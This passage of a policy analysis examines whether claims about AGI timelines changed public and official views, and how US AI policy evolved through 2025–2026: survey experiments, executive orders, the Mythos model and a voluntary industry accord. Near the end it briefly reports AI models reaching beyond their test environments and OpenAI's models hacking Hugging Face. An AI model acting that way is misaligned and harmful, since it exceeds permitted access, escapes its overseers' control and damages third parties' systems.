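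The hardest test for the company is accepting a rule it can't later escape. Anthropic can end its voluntary waiting period at any time, and it could dismiss evaluators it had invited. Supporting a law that removed those choices would be more convincing, especially if the law gave no advantage to the leading company.

A company might fail these tests and still believe what it says, because sincere companies also face pressure not to slow down while their competitors don't. Failing the tests is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off, but a strong reason not to accept the company's voluntary promises in place of law.

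## Do timeline claims change what people and officials want?

Companies and their critics tend to assume that talk of imminent AGI changes people's views. Lehane opened OpenAI's letter to the White House with such talk, and AlgorithmWatch fears that it distracts officials from present harms. Few researchers have tested this assumption, and most of those who have come close studied the public rather than officials.

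### What happens when people read a date

The most direct test is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", capable of replacing workers from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

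The three groups that read a forecast were, taken together, modestly more worried about unemployment than the fourth, but nearer dates generally didn't increase the worry. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news story from Menon's university, reports that people who read nearer dates were slightly more anxious, but not significantly more than those who read distant ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggested that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

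The forecasts did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. But these policies address unemployment. Even a limit on automation mainly restricts employers who want to replace staff, whereas disclosure requirements, tests and licences restrict the companies that build the models. Someone could be indifferent to retraining schemes and still want the government to test a system that might exist in two years.

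Reading the forecasts also barely changed when participants expected jobs to disappear. A timeline claim can affect people's policy views only if they believe it and then want something different because of it, and most of these participants did not come to believe it. Menon and Zhang therefore provide good evidence that reading one forecast persuades few people, but much less evidence about what people want once they believe AGI is two years away.

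Their experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point difference on a yes-or-no question, but would often miss a difference of three or four points.

Many people expect AGI much later than the companies forecast, or never. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those put it more than 20 years away. Oddly, more respondents (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some may have thought a machine could outwit people without being able to do manual work, but others had probably never considered the two questions together. About a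 quarter of the people invited took part, and Swedes may not resemble Americans, but a public like this one would find a forecast of AGI by 2028 hard to believe.

### Stories about what AI will do

Descriptions of AI's consequences seem to change what people want more than claims about when AGI will arrive. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene.

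| Statement | Change in the share wanting politicians to intervene |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic: fewer jobs and worse conditions | +6.7 points |
| Balanced: an uncertain future | +4.0 points |
| Optimistic: higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 points |

The statements described what AI would do to workers, and each also promised policies to match, so the promises may have caused part of the change. The change was also in whether people wanted any intervention at all. When Battiston and colleagues asked which policy people preferred, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, although the pessimistic one raised support for a robot tax more than the optimistic one did. Menon and Zhang asked only about particular policies, which may be one reason they found no effect.

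High existing support for regulation does not seem enough to explain the weak effects. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered, though the institute is an advocacy group and wrote the alternatives. But in the study by Battiston and colleagues, where 64% of the control group already favoured intervention, a pessimistic statement still raised support by nearly seven points.

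People may also support a policy without acting on it. Almost 43% of their participants said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, concede that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They find that people become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

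### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics say that AGI talk is a distraction, and researchers can test that claim, at least on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five, with short introductions, about AI wiping out humanity, harms it was already causing, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

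Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them dismiss present harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those, by 0.18 points. People in every group thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than extinction.

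One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore against the distraction theory, but it comes from people who answered questions right after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might affect people differently.

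These experiments can't test the version of the theory that concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A reader can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a legislative committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has fewer weeks left for hiring software. Kayser-Bril's complaint about the European Commission's change of direction concerned this competition for official attention.

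### What researchers have learned from officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Democrats were more strongly in favour than Republicans, but Republican support grew too.

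The 18-point rise is far too large to be chance in samples of this size, and it is nearly three times the rise in demand for intervention that Battiston and colleagues produced with their pessimistic statement. This suggests that officials respond more to AI they can see and use than to forecasts. But Hatz and colleagues had no comparison group of officials who had never heard of ChatGPT, so they can't separate its effect from that of other events that year, including the extinction warnings that scientists and company leaders issued in May 2023. Local officials also have little power over frontier developers.

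The closest thing to a test of how dates affect officials is in an appendix to the same study. Some officials received a prompt about the year 2100, and it had no significant effect, which fits what Menon and Zhang found among the public. But 2100 is so far off that the result doesn't show how officials would respond to a claim that AGI will arrive before the next election.

State legislators have more power over developers, as California and New York have shown. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned the offices to six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. They then recorded who clicked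 on the links or signed up for a webinar.

Compared with the plain background, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if five offices in a hundred would have responded anyway, a 34% rise brings the number to between six and seven. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives two of the subjects used: growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Legislators were equally interested in competition and ethics, whatever their party.

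This counts against the idea that legislators will listen only if somebody mentions China. But a click shows only that someone in the office was curious, not how the legislator would vote. None of the emails gave a date for AGI. Schiff and Schiff also sent them a year before ChatGPT, when many of the offices had never dealt with an AI bill. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, so the same emails might have less effect today.

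More recent evidence comes from a group that mostly expects AGI soon. Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Of the 111, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 87% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. As a group, they favoured caution over speed and wanted guardrails, but had little confidence that institutions could provide them.

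So officials can expect AGI within six years and still want more restraint. The survey can't show whether they want it because they expect AGI soon, since it didn't experimentally vary their beliefs about timelines. More than nine in ten respondents had already worked on AI policy, and the survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. Many of the limits respondents supported concern military uses of AI. For example, 96% wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which has little to do with how a state or Congress oversees OpenAI.

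Members of Congress seem to think about AGI much less. *What Washington Says About AGI* scored their public statements and found that roughly 20 members, under 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously. Most talked about AI in terms of relations with China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to discuss it only in those terms. If that is right, many members may favour or oppose oversight without any view on when AGI will arrive.

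### The experiment nobody has run

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given legislators or their staff different dates for AGI and then compared what they wanted. Each existing study uses part of this design.

| Study | Officials? | Different dates? | Oversight of developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | No | 2026, 2030 and 2060 | No, policies on unemployment |
| Battiston and colleagues | No | No | Partly, curbs on large technology companies |
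| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No | Asked in one experiment, but not the article's subject |
| Hatz and colleagues | Yes, local | Only a prompt about 2100 | Yes, AI regulation in general |
| Schiff and Schiff | Yes, state | No | No, clicks and webinars |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Mostly | No, asked for people's own forecasts | Partly, mixed with military limits |

A useful experiment would give one group of officials a short timeline and another a long one. Real forecasts differ enough to do this without deceiving anyone. One group could read that 66% of the researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 survey thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years, and the other could read that the LEAP panel's median date was 2050. The two surveys defined AGI differently, so the experimenters should show everyone both results at the end.

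The experiment would also have to vary the reason for caring about the date. Half of each group could read about competition with China and half about the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a short timeline lowers support for mandatory tests by eight points among officials thinking about China and raises it by eight points among those thinking about loss of control. In an experiment that varied only the date, the average effect would be zero, and researchers would wrongly conclude that timelines have no effect.

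Officials would then say when they themselves expected AGI, which would show whether they had believed what they read. If their expected date moved and their policy views did not, the date probably matters little to them. Researchers could measure those views with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of policies, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with the public in seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The packages for officials would combine disclosure duties, mandatory tests, licences and preemption of state law. Congressional aides could also answer the question on preemption. Researchers could start from the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which reports that 57% of the aides polled preferred a combination of federal and state rules.

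Getting enough officials to answer is the hardest part. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices, or about 2%, replied. With 129 respondents split into two groups, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 25 points or more. Detecting a difference of 6.7 points, the amount by which the pessimistic statement raised the public's demand for intervention, would take about 1,750 officials. At a 2% response rate, researchers would have to invite roughly 87,000, nearly 12 times the total number of state legislators.

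Researchers could avoid the problem by watching what legislators do. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly gave members of a state legislature research on pending bills to see how it affected their support. The same method would work for an AI safety bill, with some members getting a briefing that includes an AGI forecast and others getting the briefing without it. However, the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research showing that members take cues from colleagues on the relevant committee. If members who saw the forecast persuaded others who had not, the difference between the two groups would understate the forecast's effect.

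### How far do the public's reactions carry over?

Officials might respond more strongly than the public to claims that AGI is near. The Americans who read about AI arriving in 2026 may not have believed it, whereas most of the national security practitioners already expected AGI by 2032. Officials also hear the claim many times, often from a chief executive with a specific request, while the survey respondents read one paragraph. That repetition could equally make officials harder to persuade, because those who have heard Altman and Amodei testify learn little from another forecast.

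Party loyalty also affects officials more directly. Jacobson and colleagues found that the parties broadly agreed on AI in the states from 2019 to 2022, but that this agreement narrowed as legislators began to connect AI with issues that already divided the parties and as lobbying became better organised. A legislator who has taken a side may then cite whichever predicted date for AGI supports it. Sacks and Krishnan wanted light regulation while saying that AGI was not imminent, so persuading them that it was imminent might have changed their reasons but not their policy.

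The finding most likely to carry over is that a predicted date alone persuades few people, because it appears among the public and, more weakly, among the local officials. The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over. Nor, probably, does the finding that stories about extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, because officials have to choose what to work on. Nobody has tested whether a short timeline makes officials want weaker oversight of developers, so lobbyists who expect that effect and critics who fear it are both guessing.

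## Did timeline claims shape American policy?

In January 2025 the new Trump administration began dismantling federal oversight of AI. By June 2026 it was asking developers to let government experts examine their best models before wider release. AI companies predicted throughout this period that AGI was near, but that doesn't mean their predictions caused the change. If the predictions had caused it, officials would probably have mentioned them in explaining their decisions, and policy should have shifted when the predictions did. Officials may instead have been responding to what AI could already do, to accidents, to China or to voters.

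### Clearing away rules

President Trump signed the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 23 January, a few weeks after Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. Its stated aims were prosperity, national security and AI free from "ideological bias", and it did not mention AGI. Trump had also pledged to undo Biden's AI safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026), so his decision can be explained without a new forecast.

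Trump's officials mostly thought people were exaggerating what AI could do. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes this as the common view among Trump officials at the time. In October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic had the most specific forecast of the three companies that wrote to the White House in spring 2025, and its warnings seem to have made Sacks suspicious of it.

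Congress considered the ten-year freeze on state AI laws in the same months. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly every Republican senator must have voted against a policy that their own party had passed in the House. The vote count doesn't reveal anyone's reasons, but neither side's arguments relied much on a date for AGI. Most of the objections that the Senate Commerce Committee collected were about harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and Senator Cruz had defended the idea of a freeze by comparing AI to the early internet.

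Trump then tried to get some of what Congress had refused through an executive order. He signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them, and it started work on federal disclosure rules that might override state ones.

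In the order, Trump argued that fifty sets of rules were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that America was in a race with its adversaries. He also said that some states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some were regulating beyond their borders. He described the country as still "in the earliest days of this technological revolution". That is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was two years away, though he may have meant only that the largest effects were still to come.

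The industry's case for a single national rule didn't depend on AGI being near either. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue it expected from faster AI adoption by businesses. The estimate relied on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

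That December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) records his objections to each federal attempt. But threats can change what states do. Trump's order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and both the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have contributed, though Colorado could have had other reasons.

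### The letter to Utah

The administration put more direct pressure on Utah. Like California's SB 53, HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state. They would also have needed a child protection plan if they had a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

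On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". A Utah House committee had supported the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which takes the letter's wording from another news site, credits the White House with helping to stop it. The quoted sentence gives no reason for the opposition. The opposition is also odd because HB 286 was partly a child-safety bill, and the December order said that the administration's proposal to Congress should leave state child-safety laws alone.

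Opposing the White House did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote.

On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The trade group's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underscored the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. Butler's group called it "light on protection". Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced a model that made many officials want the government to do more.

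### What Mythos changed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Besides the thousands of serious flaws already mentioned, it gave three examples:

- The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it.
- It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
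- It combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

People had worked on this software for decades, so officials could see the danger without a theory about AGI. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of large technology companies and a bank, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws. It also predicted that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely.

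Officials reacted within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called the chief executives of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said later. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos and told the heads of the main AI companies on a call, "We all need to work together on this." PBS reported that even Sacks said people should "take this seriously", but added that one always has to ask whether Anthropic is using fear as a tactic.

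The White House also blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) describes this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. The government did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

Developments other than Mythos could also have pushed the administration toward oversight. Sacks had left his White House post in late March, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then took over AI policy, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. A Pew survey had also found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Bessent and Vance were reacting to Mythos in particular, and the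 plans that followed were about hacking, which suggests the model mattered most.

By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release, with Britain's system as a template. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 6 May that future models should go through a process and be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Wiles publicly rebuked him, and he soon told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

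The government couldn't agree on who should do the testing either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Days later, its staff were told without explanation to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Intelligence agencies also wanted to do the testing. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent privately complained that a White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

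Sacks, who still co-chaired a council of presidential advisers, came closest to using a timeline claim in this dispute. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so". He concluded that America should strengthen its computer systems, and said that "the real issue is not what the American labs do". His forecast is much easier to believe and act on than a forecast of AGI, because it was about one ability that an American model had just demonstrated.

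### The order Trump did not sign

The order officials had drafted by mid-May was mild. Most of it required the government to improve its own cybersecurity. Developers could also choose to give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 90 days early, so the agencies could find dangerous abilities and prepare defences. The draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Some other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

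Some of Trump's supporters thought the draft was too weak. That week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to make testing mandatory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some of them were already on planes to Washington. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. Earlier that week he had told those officials that he could accept the order, although he wanted a shorter review period.

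*Silicon Override* (2026), an Indian newspaper's reprint of the Washington Post's account of that week, reports Sacks's objections and how officials answered them.

| Sacks's objection | Reply from officials or in the draft |
|---|---|
| Companies would in practice need the government's approval to release a model | The draft ruled out mandatory licensing |
| Reviews would slow innovation and lose the race to China | Without reviews, China could use new models to attack the United States |
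| Companies would have to delay small updates | Minor updates would not have to wait |
| A future administration could abuse the system | The order would not bind a future administration anyway |

The last reply does not fully answer Sacks, because a later president would inherit a running testing system and could make it compulsory. But cancelling the order would not have stopped that president from creating one. In his point about China, Sacks also overlooks that delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay work on the next one.

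Trump cited the race with China, and did not mention AGI, when he explained why he had delayed the executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He also mentioned jobs and said that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*.

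Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who said more bluntly that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Other news outlets later attributed the second remark to Sacks or to a government official, but Axios identified the speaker only as someone familiar with the matter. If the remark is accurate, people close to the decision saw the order as a concession to those who fear AGI and liked it less for that reason.

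Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are less clear. Axios reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post's source put their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters he was postponing the order but before he told his staff it could not go ahead. Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". Semafor reported that Musk and others succeeded because officials on Hassett's council and in Vance's office already sympathised with them. Sacks's call is therefore the best-documented cause, and the executives may only have confirmed a decision Trump had already made.

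The clearest use of a timeline in this episode came from outside the government. The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in the Lawfare article *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the next three years would probably be the turning point for the technology. They concluded that America could not risk deciding on impulse and needed a settled process before a crisis forced it to improvise one. They admitted that a 90-day review has drawbacks and that CAISI might not have enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

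### The order he signed

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. The main difference was that the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The shorter period was roughly what Sacks had asked for before he turned against the draft.

Just Security points out that the 30-day review comes before a developer shares its model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners might then have the model to themselves indefinitely, so the public could wait much longer than a month. Many news reports described the 30 days as a review before public release.

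Experts disagreed about how much the administration's approach had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a fundamental shift. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Mythos had done very little to change the approach. The main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. Both descriptions are partly right. Trump had given the federal government a formal role in examining frontier models for the first time, but he had not required any developer to do anything.

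The order's scope is good evidence that officials were responding to Mythos rather than preparing for AGI. The text in the Federal Register requires the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by measuring their "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials who had just read about Mythos would have written something much like this. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of human control, or AI that builds its successors, and officials preparing for AGI would probably have wanted to test for some of these. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* also attributes the order to Mythos, along with pressure from voters and from Bannon's wing of the party.

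Trump's change of mind between 21 May and 2 June is harder to explain. The capabilities of Mythos and China were the same on both dates. The shorter review period may have satisfied the opponents. CSIS thinks it was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and those who sympathised with the industry. Republican voters' support for testing may also have made it politically risky to drop the order altogether.

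Two days after the signing, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill, which would preempt state laws for three years. Trahan said that the threats from AI "are here and growing by the day" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte wanted to keep America in the lead. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs an AI safety group, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states needed to respond to harms from "fast-moving technology". All three were talking about AI's rapid progress, but none of their remarks depended on when AGI would arrive.

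### From "hoax" to accord

September 2026 was a good test of whether company leaders could influence Trump by warning about the future. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk at least partly agreed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had alarmed many people with a warning on X. Even Senator Cruz, who had wanted states to leave AI alone for ten years, said that AI posed "a catastrophic risk".

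Trump moved in the opposite direction, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!'*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He also claimed that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He was making a very simple version of the race argument and gave no timeline for winning.

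Two weeks later he had lunch with the companies' leaders at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should set up:

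1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

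The accord goes further than the June order in some ways, because it covers more than hacking and includes outside audits. But it has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it morally binding. Earlier in the day he had promised never to "stifle" AI, and he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

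Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom he sat next to at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping the week before, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang helped him win support from the other guests. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

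Both Zuckerberg and Huang had played down the danger of runaway AI, so fear of AGI probably doesn't explain their work on the accord. A voluntary agreement may have appealed to them because Congress was discussing binding ones. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and denied that it was meant to be the last word.

Recent accidents had a more visible influence. The clause about models hacking other systems followed reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and those incidents are the most likely reason it was included.

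The accord's title is poor evidence of what the White House believed about superintelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term now covers any AI, including the chatbot the administration launched that day to help people use government services. Researchers who count mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will see a sharp rise after September 2026, almost entirely because of this change in wording.

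### The midterms and the FRONTIER Act

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the result can't separate voters who feared AGI from those who feared higher electricity bills. Days after the election, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*). The timing suggests that being seen with AI executives had become awkward, but it doesn't prove that this was why the panel was cancelled.

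The FRONTIER Act changed more clearly. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These were the core of Utah's HB 286. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with only floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. A future bill like HB 286 might then survive, depending on who decides whether it meets that test.

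The election probably made this possible. Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. A Democratic majority makes losing a Republican partner less of a problem and improves the bill's chance of passing. But Trahan had faced pressure to change the bill for months before the election. In June, Carson's group ran advertisements opposing preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators, from 42 states in total, signed a letter that month opposing the three-year freeze.

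The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Of the federal proposals in this period, this one is most clearly connected to AGI forecasts, because many of the shortest timelines depend on AI building better AI. But by November AI systems were already doing a large share of the research at Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether Trahan added the requirement because of what companies predicted or because of what they were already doing.

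### Forecasts or events?

If forecasts decided what people wanted, those who expected AGI soon should have taken the same side in May 2026. They didn't.

| Person | What he had said about timing | Position on the May order |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI possible within one to two years | His company was in favour |
| Altman | Early superintelligence perhaps two years away | His company was in favour |
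| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight" | Reportedly against |
| Musk | AGI by the end of 2026 | Reportedly against, but says he did not know what was in it |
| Sacks | No "rapid take-off" under way, as of August 2025 | Against |

One could not have predicted these five people's positions on the order from their timelines. Zuckerberg and Sacks both opposed it, though they disagreed about how AI would develop. Altman expected superintelligence fairly soon, as Zuckerberg did, but disagreed with him about the order. Five people are a small sample, however, and all of them also had commercial or political interests.

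The timing of decisions also suggests that forecasts didn't drive policy. Amodei's predicted dates barely moved between January 2025 and June 2026. During that time the administration dismissed warnings about AI, considered mandatory reviews, called off an order for voluntary ones, and then signed a milder version of it. Dates that barely moved can't explain these reversals. Mythos can explain why officials became interested in April, and Sacks's phone call can explain why Trump pulled the order in May.

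Events don't fully explain the policy either. In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a more alarming demonstration than anything in Anthropic's April announcement, yet the federal government still imposed no new duties on developers. Trump preferred a voluntary accord. Demonstrated dangers seem to have determined what officials talked about, while party politics and the influence of a few executives limited what they did. Musk, Sacks and the big AI companies are important political donors, and according to the Post they could be central to the Republican Party's future fundraising.

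Trump cited the race with China both when he weakened oversight and when he refused to strengthen it, so the race explains his general preference for weaker oversight well, but not why he made exceptions. Some of his officials also cited China as a reason to test models, because Chinese hackers might exploit flaws that the government had not found.

Forecasts could still have mattered indirectly. A company that expects powerful AI soon has more reason to look for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic found the flaws, announced them and withheld the model. Officials would have known much less about Mythos if a less worried company had built it. Forecasts may also have made Trump and Sacks value America's lead over China more, even if neither said so, since "Whoever wins AI, wins" makes little sense unless AI will soon matter enormously.

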